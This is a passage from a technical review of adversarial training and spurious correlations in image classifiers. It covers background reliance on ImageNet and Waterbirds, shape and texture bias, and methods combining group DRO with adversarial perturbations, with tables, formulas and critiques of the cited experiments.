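| core feature has mean 2y | 98.9% | 88.1% | 83.7% |
| core feature has mean 3y | 99.9% | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| background is ±0.1 | 94.3% | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| no faint features | 31.8% | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| no faint features, background is ±0.1 | 31.8% | 84.1% | 78.8% |

A strong core feature almost eliminates the problem. When its mean is 3y, it outweighs the background, and adversarial training alone gives high accuracy in every group, with or without an attack. If networks could recognise birds' shapes this easily, there would be little reason to combine the remedies.

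If the background is faint instead (±0.1), it lies within the attacker's budget. The attacker can set it to zero, so adversarial training drops it along with the faint features. Adversarial training on the biased data then gives the same classifier as the full combination. The noise added to unlearnable examples is often a faint shortcut like this.

In the example, the classifier uses only the sign of the background, which an attack cannot flip when the background's magnitude is larger than ε. Moayeri and colleagues find a stricter condition in a linear regression model, where ℓ∞ training increases reliance on spurious features only if those features have a larger scale than the core features.

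Changing the budget ε doesn't make adversarial training work in the original example. With ε = 0.05, the faint features keep half their weight and clean minority accuracy is 85.8%, but the classifier is protected only against much smaller attacks. With ε between 1 and 3, the attacker can erase the core feature but not the background, so adversarial training produces a classifier that uses only the background and gets every minority example wrong. Protecting against a full change of background would require ε = 6, which would also let the attacker reverse the core feature.

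In the last row of the table, where the background is fragile and there are no faint features to lose, adversarial training even improves minority accuracy, from 31.8% to 84.1%. In their study of adversarial perturbations and distribution robustness, Wang and colleagues find similar gains in a model with one core feature and one spurious feature, both normally distributed. Their measure of how easy each feature is to classify is its separability, m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, where μ is the feature's mean and Σ its covariance.

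To keep the analysis tractable, one classifier is trained on clean data, and a second is trained on the same data after it has been perturbed once against the first. When the spurious feature was more separable than the core feature and closely tied to the label, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations lowered accuracy on balanced test data. ℓ∞ perturbations could raise accuracy when the correlation was moderate or when the core feature was more separable. Experiments that recomputed the perturbations at every training step gave matching results, but they used only artificial data and linear classifiers.

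Separability also helps explain the worked example because it adds up over independent features. The core and faint features together have a separability of 1 + 400 · 0.01 = 5, but without the faint features, only 1 is left to compete with the background. Wang and colleagues' model has no group of faint but valid features, so it omits the main source of harm in the example.

The number of such features in real images is uncertain. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* offers some support from linear classifiers trained on handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to weakly correlated features, while the robust one gave none to features below a certain correlation threshold. But the example also assumes that faint features predict the label equally well in every group. If they predicted it only in the majority groups, dropping them could raise minority accuracy, and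 adversarial training would look better than it does in the example.

Another assumption, unlimited data, favours ERM and balancing. It rules out the memorisation that makes reweighting fail in large networks, and it lets ERM learn 400 tiny weights exactly. With few examples, some of those weights would reflect noise. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when training data was limited, most clearly on handwritten digits, but that the benefit became a loss as the training set grew.

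## What adversarial training does to backgrounds, texture and other visible cues

The calculations so far show that adversarial training can increase or reduce a classifier's reliance on the background, depending on which features the images contain. Moayeri and colleagues measured the effect in 35 adversarially trained networks and mostly found more reliance on backgrounds. They also proposed a cause other than the loss of faint features in the constructed example.

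### Splitting the weight splits the attack

The theory uses regression, where the target is a number instead of a class. Each input X is a list of normally distributed features with covariance Σ, some of them core and the rest spurious. The target is

Y = θ₀ · X + W

where W is noise with variance σ_w² and θ₀ is zero for every spurious feature. The spurious features correlate with the core ones but add no information to them, so ordinary training with unlimited data finds θ₀ and ignores them.

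Adversarial training instead minimises the average of (Y − θ · (X + δ))² for the worst δ within an ℓp budget of ε. This worst case has an exact solution. The attacker can shift the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and always shifts it away from Y. The squared error becomes (|Y − θ · X| + ε‖θ‖_q)², and averaging it over the data gives the theorem:

L(θ) = (1 − 2/π) · σ_θ² + (√(2/π) · σ_θ + ε‖θ‖_q)², with σ_θ² = (θ − θ₀)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ₀) + σ_w²

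The typical error without an attack, σ_θ, is smallest at θ₀. The other term, ε‖θ‖_q, is the most an attack can add to the error, and it can move the solution away from θ₀. ‖θ‖_q is the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 budget, the Euclidean length of θ for ℓ2, and the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞.

Suppose that one core feature with variance 1 determines Y, and that the training data also contain a spurious feature that is an exact copy of it. A model can then put all its weight on the core feature or share it between the two, and its clean predictions are the same. How far an attacker can shift those predictions is not:

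| Weights | ℓ1 budget | ℓ2 budget | ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| core 1, copy 0 | ε | ε | ε |
| core ½, copy ½ | 0.50ε | 0.71ε | ε |
| core 0, copy ⅓ (copy three times as large) | 0.33ε | 0.33ε | 0.33ε |

When a model splits its weight between two features, an attacker limited by an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget has to divide that budget between them. Splitting the weight doesn't help under ℓ∞, because the attacker can change every feature by the full budget. A spurious feature with a larger scale helps even under ℓ∞, because the model needs only a small weight on it, which also reduces the effect of the attacker's changes.

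If the copy stops following the core feature and becomes independent noise of the same size as before, the mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.5 when the weight is split evenly between the core feature and the copy. It rises to 2 when all the weight is on the enlarged copy, which is twice the error of always predicting the average.

Moayeri and colleagues solved the problem numerically for two core and three spurious features with weaker correlations. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, a larger budget moved more of the squared weight to the spurious features. Under ℓ1, the spurious share eventually levelled off at the fraction of features that are spurious, because a penalty on the largest weight favours equal weights. Under ℓ∞, the spurious features got no weight until they were scaled up. When the researchers then added random noise to the way the spurious features depended on the core ones, it always harmed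 a model with access to all the features more than one restricted to the core features.

In the constructed example, the background kept its weight while competing features lost theirs. In this model, the weight on the spurious features grows. Both can happen in one network, and the experiments on images don't distinguish between the two effects.

The theorem has limits that its authors acknowledge. It assumes that core and spurious features occupy different parts of the input, which suits a background or an extra object but not a colour cast over the whole image. It also describes the expected loss, not the model that training produces from a finite sample.

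### Backgrounds in ImageNet networks

The main experiments use publicly released ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, adversarially trained on ImageNet. Each network was trained at five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.1% at the largest ℓ2 budget and 54.5% at the largest ℓ∞ budget. A fair test of background reliance has to allow for this general decline.

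Moayeri and colleagues first compared networks' accuracy on two kinds of unfamiliar images. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar corruptions to ImageNet pictures, degrading both object and background. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects taken in people's homes, and 113 of its classes also occur in ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was roughly the same fraction of ordinary accuracy for all the networks. On ObjectNet, that fraction was lower for adversarially trained networks, so their drop in ordinary accuracy doesn't fully explain their drop on ObjectNet.

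The researchers attribute the extra loss to broken spurious correlations, but ObjectNet's photos also show objects from odd angles and in odd positions. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, tested networks from the same public collection on sixteen broad classes. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 3 lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 73.9% to 63.8% on rotated images, but only from 97.2% to 92.8% in a test that removed colour. Some of the ObjectNet loss could therefore come from the objects' orientation rather than their surroundings.

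Background swaps on ImageNet-9 give cleaner evidence. One test set places each object on a background from another picture of the same class, and the other places it on a random background. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two sets. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger gap than the ordinarily trained network, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did.

A less accurate network has less accuracy to lose, which makes its gap look smaller, so a count of five out of ten can look like no effect even when there is one. As a share of accuracy on the same-class backgrounds, the gap was 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget and 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

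For Waterbirds, the researchers froze each network's features and trained a new last layer on the usual biased training set. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger gap between majority and minority accuracy than the ordinary network. On both datasets, the gaps grew almost steadily with the budget.

This test shows what a layer trained on biased data can get from the features. A larger gap could mean that the features describe backgrounds better or birds worse, since either makes the background more useful relative to the bird. The drop of almost twenty points on ImageNet suggests that poorer bird features are at least part of the reason. The networks also never trained on attacked Waterbirds images. When Chiu and Ma trained on such images, with a small ℓ∞ budget, worst-group accuracy rose slightly.

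Another test adds noise to either the object or the background and compares the drops in accuracy, adjusting for the network's overall robustness to noise. Both kinds of adversarial training made networks less sensitive to the object relative to the background on RIVAL10, which has ten very different classes, but only ℓ2 training did so on Salient ImageNet-1M, which has all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

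Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that this reflects the theorem's condition on scale. With ten classes, turning one class's typical background into another's takes a large change, but with a thousand classes a small change may be enough. The conjecture fits the results, though they did not measure the scale of backgrounds in either dataset.

The findings also held for ten versions of a wider ResNet-50 and, with an ℓ2 budget of 3, for five other architectures. The largest gap among the wide networks, at an ℓ2 budget of 5, was 50% larger than that of the network's ordinary counterpart. In a few wide networks with ℓ∞ training, the gap shrank instead. The researchers say their theory doesn't explain this, because in their model ordinary training already gives the spurious features no weight, so adversarial training cannot reduce it.

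### Spurious cues that an attacker cannot reverse

If spurious features can dilute an attack, adding one should make a network harder to attack as long as the feature remains reliable. The red and green tints on CIFAR-10 tested this, and accuracy under attack rose with the strength of the correlation. The tint adds 0.25 to one colour channel on a scale from 0 to 1, though Moayeri and colleagues call it slight. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 could remove only about an eighth of it. Brightening or darkening pictures by a quarter, according to their class, had the same effect.

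They repeated the test with real backgrounds. For each adversarially trained network, they fine-tuned one copy on ImageNet-9 pictures with same-class backgrounds, which are informative about the class, and another on pictures with random backgrounds. They then attacked each copy on the kind of pictures it was fine-tuned on. The copies fine-tuned with same-class backgrounds were more accurate, and in nearly all cases their advantage was larger under attack than on clean pictures.

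These results are a reason to expect adversarial training to keep a background cue. They also mean that when adversarial accuracy rises on images with the usual backgrounds, part of the gain may come from the model relying on those backgrounds.

### When small perturbations reduce the reliance

The trade-off can disappear in the model of Wang and colleagues, where it depends on the separability m of each feature. For a single number with mean ±μ and variance 1, m = μ². The core feature has separability m₁ and the spurious one m₂. A linear classifier gives the core feature its natural weight and the spurious feature τ times its own. The accuracy on clean data is then

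- majority groups: Φ( (m₁ + τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) )
- minority groups: Φ( (m₁ − τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label in 95% of the training data. If m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 4, the most accurate linear classifier has τ = 0.45, and its accuracy is 98.1% in the majority groups and 28.0% in the minority groups. If m₁ = 4 and m₂ = 1, τ is 0.69 and the accuracies are 98.7% and 94.1%. The spurious feature has a larger multiplier in the second case, but the core feature usually outweighs the spurious one.

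A two-stage substitute for adversarial training perturbs the data once against a first classifier, then trains a second classifier on the perturbed data. ℓ2 perturbations lowered accuracy on balanced data, but ℓ∞ perturbations could raise it when the bias was moderate or the core feature was more separable than the spurious one.

A rough calculation suggests why. An ℓ∞ perturbation reduces each feature's average signal by the same amount, ε. That signal is μ₁ for the core feature and (2p − 1)μ₂ for the spurious one, where p is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The weaker signal loses the larger fraction, so reliance on the spurious feature should fall when (2p − 1)μ₂ is less than μ₁. With μ₁ = μ₂ = 1, p = 0.75 and ε = 0.01, the core feature loses 1% of its signal and the spurious feature loses 2%. If μ₂ is instead 2 and p is 0.95, the core feature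 still loses 1% but the spurious feature loses 0.6%.

An ℓ2 perturbation moves each feature in proportion to its weight. In this model, the first classifier gives the core feature more weight relative to its average signal than it gives the spurious feature, so the perturbation always removes a larger fraction of the core feature's signal.

The analysis relies on artificial data and linear classifiers, and it uses ε = 0.01 for features with a standard deviation of 1. Its theoretical results therefore show the direction in which a very weak attack shifts the classifier, but not how far a strong attack would shift it. Wang and colleagues also point out that separability is hard to measure in real images. Their analysis could plausibly explain the mixed ℓ∞ results on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, and the wide networks whose gap shrank, but it has not been checked on any of them.

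### More shape, less texture

Other researchers instead describe adversarial training as a move away from shortcuts. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, argued that ordinary networks rely too much on texture and too little on shape. Their cue-conflict test measures shape bias on images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported that adversarially trained networks capture shape better and depend less on texture.

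Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, put numbers on the change. They adversarially trained three kinds of network with an ℓ2 budget of 3. When a network named either the shape's class or the texture's, it chose shape 67% of the time on average, compared with 25% for ordinary networks. These are their results for ResNet-50. All rows but the first give accuracy on altered versions of pictures that both networks had originally classified correctly:

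| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| shape and texture in conflict: shape chosen | 22.2% | 70.4% |
| picture cut into squares and scrambled | 58.0% | 34.5% |
| texture replaced by a random style | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| picture reduced to pure black and white | 17.0% | 53.9% |
| silhouette only | 4.0% | 22.3% |
| common corruptions (ImageNet-C) | 56.9% | 48.8% |

Scrambling an image destroys shape but leaves local texture. It hurt the adversarially trained network more than the standard one, while removing texture hurt it less. Gavrikov and colleagues found the same shift toward shape under ℓ∞ training and in transformers. Training with a budget of 4/255 raised the share of all conflict images classified by shape from 17.4% to 43.1% for a ResNet-50 and from 25.6% to 46.8% for a small transformer, compared with 77.6% for people.

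However, the cue-conflict test has serious flaws. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that its images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture an unfair advantage. They instead removed one kind of cue at a time. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up local shape. Ordinary networks may therefore depend less on texture than the cue-conflict test suggested.

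Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, retested whether adversarial training increases the preference for shape, using twelve ResNet-50s. On the old test, the preference for shape rose from 22% to 74% at an ℓ2 budget of 5. On their own images, the preference did not change significantly (p = 0.489).

Their test presents shape and texture separately, as white outlines on black and as rearranged patches from inside an object. It scores a network by the average of 1/r, where r is the rank the network gives the correct class. Sensitivity to texture fell in all twelve networks, and sensitivity to shape fell in nine. At the ℓ2 budget of 5, the shape score fell from 0.56 to 0.43 and the texture score from 0.57 to 0.50. A shape-preference score can hide such losses, because it rises whenever texture recognition declines faster than shape recognition.

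This is good evidence that adversarial training doesn't give networks a better grasp of shape in general, but weaker evidence that the relative preference stays the same. Kim and colleagues expected adversarial training to have no effect on preference and validated their images partly by checking this, so the result can't also count as an independent finding. A real change could also fail to reach significance across twelve networks. Kim and colleagues did find a significant shift when they applied Burgert and colleagues' test to the same networks.

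The kind of shape tested may explain some of the disagreement. Adversarially trained networks are better at recognising silhouettes, which are broad filled areas. Gavrikov and colleagues found that adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 3 raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on silhouettes from 48.1% to 60.6%, but on line drawings of edges only from 23.8% to 25.6%. Kim and colleagues' outlines are also thin lines. Adversarial training thus seems to make networks favour large, solid forms rather than shape in general.

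### Frequency or strength?

Gavrikov and colleagues explain the shift by spatial frequency, which is high for fine detail and low for broad areas of colour. Attacks on ordinary networks mostly alter fine detail, so adversarial training should make a network ignore it and rely on coarse structure. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 3 lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on pictures containing only fine detail from 33.7% to 26.2%. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, it lowered the small transformer's accuracy on such pictures from 69.8% to 37.0%.

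Chen and colleagues found smoother filters in adversarially trained AlexNet and GoogLeNet networks, though not on average in ResNet-50. The first layer of the adversarially trained AlexNet also let less random noise through. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) searched for small image changes that best tell networks apart. Most layers of ordinary networks responded more to changes that looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of adversarially trained networks responded more to smooth changes in patches of colour or to shading around edges.

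Spatial frequency does not fully explain what adversarial training changes. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise to one band of frequencies at a time and measured how much noise it took to reduce a network's accuracy to 50%. Across 76 networks, the range of frequencies in which noise did harm was two to four times as wide as for people, and adversarial training widened it further. If a network had only stopped using fine detail, its range should be narrower, unless it grew at the coarse end. The test images also had only 20% of their normal contrast, which in itself makes them harder for adversarially trained networks.

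Gavrikov and colleagues found one of the largest losses at low contrast, where the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 32.1%. They attribute this to the unusual frequency content of such images, but a simpler explanation is that lowering contrast weakens every pattern. An adversarially trained network has learned to disregard patterns weak enough for an attacker to produce, and at low contrast even the outline of a large object may be that weak. Adversarial training would then favour strong patterns, and fine detail would suffer most because it is usually fainter than broad areas of light and colour.

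### How a network can use less texture and more background

Some of the same networks appear in both sets of findings. On images whose shape and texture indicate different classes, the public ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 classified by shape in 74% of the cases where its answer matched either cue, compared with 22% for the ordinary network. It also lost about twice as large a share of its accuracy as the ordinary network when ImageNet-9 objects were moved to random backgrounds.

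Adversarial training can make a network rely less on texture but more on background, because backgrounds also contain coarse cues. A bird has fine plumage and a solid outline, while the scene behind it has fine leaves or ripples and a large area of green or blue. Adversarial training should reduce the network's use of the fine patterns in both places and leave the strong, coarse ones. The remaining background cues are still enough to tell sea from forest, but the bird's outline may not be enough to tell a gull from a similar landbird, so the background gains influence.

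The cue-conflict test cannot detect reliance on backgrounds, because its texture covers object and background alike and leaves no scenery for the network to use. A high shape score therefore does not show whether the network will recognise a waterbird in a forest.

Size may also explain why ℓ2 training increased background reliance more consistently than ℓ∞ training did. If an attacker changes every pixel in a region by the same amount, an ℓ2 limit allows a change per pixel that is inversely proportional to the square root of the region's area. If the background fills half the picture and the bird a tenth, the attacker can change each pixel √5, or about 2.2, times as much when targeting the bird as when targeting the background. An ℓ∞ limit allows the same change per pixel in both. This is an extra reason for ℓ2 training to increase reliance on evidence that covers a large area, which in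 most photographs means the scenery.

This account is an inference from separate tests. Moayeri and colleagues replaced whole backgrounds rather than blurring them or removing their colour, so their results don't show whether the networks relied on the coarse parts of those backgrounds.

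## Methods that try to do both

Group methods leave a network easy to attack, and adversarial training often leaves it dependent on backgrounds. The most direct way to combine them is to merge their objectives, so that each training step deals with both the worst group and the worst perturbation. Chiu and Ma did this in 2022. Theirs is the only method described below that researchers tested against both problems.

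### Adversarial group DRO

The objective nests one maximum inside another:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of E over (x, y) in g of [ max over δ in S of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations within the budget. The maximum over δ comes from adversarial training, and the maximum over g comes from group DRO. Training therefore prepares the network for any mixture of the groups, with every image perturbed as harmfully as the budget allows.

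One training step goes as follows:

1. Pick a group g at random, each with the same probability, and draw a batch of images from it.
2. Start from a perturbation δ of very faint random noise.
3. Find the direction in which each colour value raises the loss, and move δ that way by η_δ · q_g, where η_δ is a step size and q_g is the group's current weight. Bring back any value that exceeds the budget. Do this five times.
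4. Update the group weights and then the network as in ordinary group DRO, but using the perturbed images.

The new element is the group weight q_g in step 3, which makes the attack stronger on harder groups. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, Chiu and Ma use a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 2/255, or about 0.0078. If a group's weight is 0.4, the attack can change each pixel by 0.004 per step and reach the budget in two steps. If the weight is 0.1, the attack can change each pixel by only 0.005 over all five steps, less than two thirds of the budget, so the network trains on a weaker attack for that group. Chiu and Ma also ran a version that leaves q_g out of step 3 and attacks every group equally.

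The table gives worst-group accuracy on CelebA for the version with equal attacks. Each cell shows accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under attack. (The paper calls the first figure "robust accuracy", although it involves no attack.)

| | Ordinary images in training | Perturbed images in training |
|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | 70.5% / 1.6% | 73.0% / 37.7% |
| **Group DRO** | 86.6% / 5.5% | 86.6% / 83.3% |

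Adversarial training raised worst-group accuracy on unaltered images by only 2.5 points, and group DRO raised worst-group accuracy under attack by only 3.9 points, which is direct evidence that each remedy alone leaves the other fault in place. The combination matched group DRO on unaltered images and lost little accuracy under attack. Its average accuracy on unaltered images was 95.2%, compared with 95.8% for ERM.

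Adversarial training alone reached an average accuracy of 95.1% under attack, but only 37.7% in the worst group. The protection it gives to most images does not necessarily extend to a small group, and someone who measured only the average would miss this.

In the worked example with a core feature, faint features and a background, combining the remedies lowered clean accuracy by 14.6 points compared with balancing alone. There is no such drop on CelebA. Hair colour covers a large area and differs strongly between the classes, so a budget of 2/255 probably erases little of the valid evidence. The result could differ with a larger budget or on a task that depends on finer detail.

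### Problems with the evidence

Most of the worst-group percentages match whole numbers of the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set. Under attack, ERM classified 3 of them correctly, group DRO 10, adversarial training 68 and the combination 150. When trained with the group-weighted attack, the combination scored 83.8%, a difference of one man, which is too small to be evidence that weighting the attack helps.

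Chance differences between training runs also look larger than most of the gains from weighting. Chiu and Ma list two group DRO networks trained on unaltered CelebA images, one in the rows for equal attacks and one in those for weighted attacks. Because neither was trained on attacked images, the two should differ only by chance, but their worst-group accuracies on unaltered images are 86.6% and 90.8%.

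The Waterbirds results have a more serious problem:

| Training | Worst group, unaltered | Worst group, attacked | Average, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| adversarial training | 75.2% | 55.5% | 38.3% |
| group DRO | 86.2% | 17.8% | 0.6% |
| both, equal attacks | 86.2% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| both, weighted attacks | 89.1% | 64.5% | 33.6% |

In every row, the worst group did better under attack than the average, so the last two columns cannot describe the same network under the same attack on the same images. Chiu and Ma selected checkpoints by "robust metrics" on the validation set, so they may have used a different checkpoint for each measure, but they do not explain the discrepancy. The Waterbirds figures only loosely support the CelebA pattern.

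The attack is also weak. Chiu and Ma describe only one attack, which takes five steps. With equal attacks, each step is larger than the whole budget. The first step changes nearly every colour value by the maximum allowed, and a later step in the other direction overshoots zero change, so the search cannot make fine adjustments. On CelebA, the combined network's average accuracy was 95.3% under attack and 95.2% without one. An effective attack should never raise accuracy, because leaving the image unchanged is always an option.

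The method also needs a group label for every training image, and Chiu and Ma used labelled groups to decide when to stop training. It therefore shares group DRO's weakness against unlabelled shortcuts.

They report that their algorithm took less than 1% longer than ERM. But it computes five extra gradients for every update, so it should have taken about six times as long, unless something other than the network, such as loading images, took up most of the time.

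### Training for the worst class

CIFAR-10 has no labelled spurious features, so Chiu and Ma treated its ten classes as the groups. This makes their objective adversarial training for the worst-performing class. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher, 2023) studied that objective in detail and tested it with stronger attacks.

Ordinary adversarial training protects some classes much better than others. *GF-Score*, an April 2026 paper on measuring such gaps, cites a finding that accuracy under attack can differ by more than 30 points between classes (*GF-Score* (2026) also lists at least seven methods for narrowing the gap). Pethick and colleagues found 74% for the best CIFAR-10 class and 23% for the worst. Their remedy draws difficult classes more often. For k classes, the probability of drawing class y is

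p_y = γ/k + (1 − γ) · q_y

where q_y grows with the class's loss on perturbed images. With γ = 0.5, half the draws are uniform, so each CIFAR-10 class keeps at least a 5% chance and training never neglects the easy ones. Choosing the class adds almost nothing to the cost of adversarial training.

The two papers' results can be compared at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Chiu and Ma: average, attacked | Worst class, attacked | Pethick and colleagues: average, attacked | Worst class, attacked |
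|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training | 79.2% | 51.4% | 51.4% | 23.5% |
| adversarial training for the worst class | 77.7% | 61.3% | 50.1% | 32.0% |

The gains for the worst class are similar, 9.9 and 8.5 points, which is good evidence for adding a maximum over groups to adversarial training. But Chiu and Ma's figures are 28 to 29 points higher throughout. Their deeper network is unlikely to explain so large a gap, since the much wider network of Mądry and colleagues scored 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent. Chiu and Ma's ERM network was also still 22.3% accurate under their attack, whereas Nakkiran's standard attack fooled an ordinary network 99.6% of the time at the same budget.

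The 83.3% on CelebA therefore probably overestimates the network's robustness. The ranking of the four networks is more believable, because all four faced the same attack and the differences are large. For comparison, when Pethick and colleagues switched from 20 steps of projected gradient descent to AutoAttack, worst-class accuracy fell to 12.6% for ordinary adversarial training and 20.7% for their method.

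The result also varies between runs. Over three runs with γ = 0.5, worst-class accuracy averaged 30.8% with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Worst-class accuracy also improved on other datasets, though from a very low level. It rose from 0% to 4% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and from 5.9% to 12.3% on STL-10, which has ten classes of larger images.

Training for the worst class does not address shortcuts. Sampling waterbirds more often mostly adds more images of waterbirds on water, so the background predicts the label as well as before.

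Newer methods still adjust training class by class. *WAT* (2023) sets the class weights from the loss on validation images instead of training images. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports large gains for cats and deer, the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 classes, and slight losses for some stronger classes.

Worst-class performance is also hard to measure when there are many classes. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports the worst 10% of classes instead of the single worst class on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have only 100 and 50 test images per class. Groups defined by both label and spurious feature are often just as small.

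### Group mixtures with other kinds of perturbation

Two methods from 2025 also combine a maximum over groups with a maximum over changes to each example, but neither is designed to stop pixel attacks. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, start from a weakness of group DRO. With only 56 waterbirds on land to learn from, the training images may not represent that group well. Their method therefore also prepares for changes within each group:

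minimise over θ: max over weights q of Σ q_g · E over (x, y) in g of [ max over z′ with ‖z′ − h(x)‖ ≤ ε_g of ℓ(last layer(z′), y) ]

The perturbation changes the features h(x) that enter the last layer, not the pixels. Its maximum size is ε_g = ε/√n_g, where n_g is the number of examples in the group, so the limit for waterbirds on land is about eight times that for landbirds on land. One gradient step approximates the inner maximum, and this takes little compute because the gradient passes through only the last layer.

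To test the method, Jo and colleagues changed the minority groups between training and testing. In one version of Waterbirds, the training set's waterbirds on land were all waterfowl and the test set's were all seabirds. In a version of CelebA, the blond men in training had no glasses and those in testing did. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Group DRO | Jo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
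| Waterbirds | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Waterbirds, different species in testing | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA, glasses only in testing | 59.8% | 72.1% |

The gain on CelebA with glasses is large. A group can evidently contain its own shift that balancing doesn't address. (Group DRO scored higher on the supposedly harder Waterbirds because the original dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. With corrected labels it scored 94.1%, and the new method 95.1%.)

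The main experiments do not include pixel attacks, and the objective gives little reason to expect much protection against them. An attacker who changes the pixels moves the features by h(x + δ) − h(x), and nothing in the objective keeps this change within ε_g. Training could even meet the objective by making all the features larger, which makes the fixed distance ε_g smaller relative to them. Regularisation may limit this growth, but it would not make the features less sensitive to pixel changes.

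Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, perturb the inputs instead. For each training example z, they search for a changed example z′ that maximises

ℓ(θ; z′) − γ · c(z, z′)

where c is the cost of the change and γ sets how heavily it counts. This is the penalty method of Sinha and colleagues, applied within each group. The algorithm then raises the weights of the groups with the highest penalised loss and updates the network.

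Adversarial group DRO already covers one kind of shift within groups, in which every image can be perturbed by up to ε, although Konti and colleagues describe such shifts as unexplored in group DRO. Their own method penalizes movement but sets no hard limit on how far any one example can move. They tested it on financial data using a network with two small hidden layers, so the results give no evidence about backgrounds or pixel attacks.

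### One perturbation for a whole domain

Xin and colleagues apply the same perturbation to every image from a domain instead of perturbing each image separately. A domain is a set of examples collected in one setting, such as photographs of different animals on grass. Unlike a group, a domain includes every label.

Domain-wise adversarial training takes a batch from each domain and moves that domain's perturbation one step in the direction that raises the batch's average loss. It then adds the perturbation to every image in the batch and updates the network. Xin and colleagues reason that a shared perturbation can raise the loss only through features the images have in common. In photographs of animals on grass, that is mostly the green background, since the animals differ in shape, position and texture. The network should therefore learn to ignore the grass.

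The method draws on invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a technique for finding features on which the same final classifier works best in every domain. Suppose the background agrees with the label 95% of the time in one domain and 75% in another. The best weight for the background is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in the first domain and ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in the second. No single weight is best in both, so IRM should drop the background and keep the shape of the bird, whose best weight is the same in every domain.

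IRM is hard to solve exactly, so the practical version multiplies the network's output by a number w and adds a penalty to the loss R_e of each domain e:

R_e + λ · (dR_e/dw at w = 1)²

If the classifier is already the best for that domain, scaling its output slightly cannot lower the loss, and the penalty is zero.

For small budgets, domain-wise training also roughly adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. Ordinary adversarial training penalises the average length of the gradient ∇ₓℓ, while the domain-wise version averages the gradients within each domain before taking the length:

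ε · ‖average of ∇ₓℓ‖

Xin and colleagues prove that the IRM penalty is the square of a reweighted version of the domain-wise penalty, apart from a term for the network's biases. The reweighting multiplies each image's gradient by the image, which can change the average greatly. The proof shows that the formulas are related, but not that reducing one penalty also reduces the other.

Domain-wise training averages the gradients before taking their length, which also matters for attacks. If the same pixel has a gradient of +1 in one image and −1 in another, the average length is 1, but the length of the average is 0. An attacker can brighten the pixel in one image and darken it in the other, but domain-wise training does not correct for this because the average gradient is zero. It is therefore unlikely to protect well against ordinary attacks, and Xin and colleagues do not report adversarial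 accuracy.

They measured accuracy on new domains in four datasets:

| Training | Coloured MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.5% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 42.6% |
| group DRO | 61.2% | 71.0% | 80.4% | 36.8% |
| IRM | 70.2% | 73.3% | 81.1% | 42.0% |
| adversarial training | 57.9% | 70.5% | 82.0% | 42.6% |
| domain-wise adversarial training | 68.4% | 72.6% | 82.0% | 42.7% |

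Coloured MNIST has handwritten digits whose colour is a spurious feature, and NICO has objects photographed in contexts that correlate with their class. PACS instead tests models on new picture styles, and Terra Incognita tests them on new wildlife-camera locations. Domain-wise training clearly beats ERM only on Coloured MNIST, where Xin and colleagues chose the settings using data from the test domain. When the settings were chosen on the training domains, the lead nearly disappeared, with domain-wise training scoring 52.1% and ERM 52.0%.

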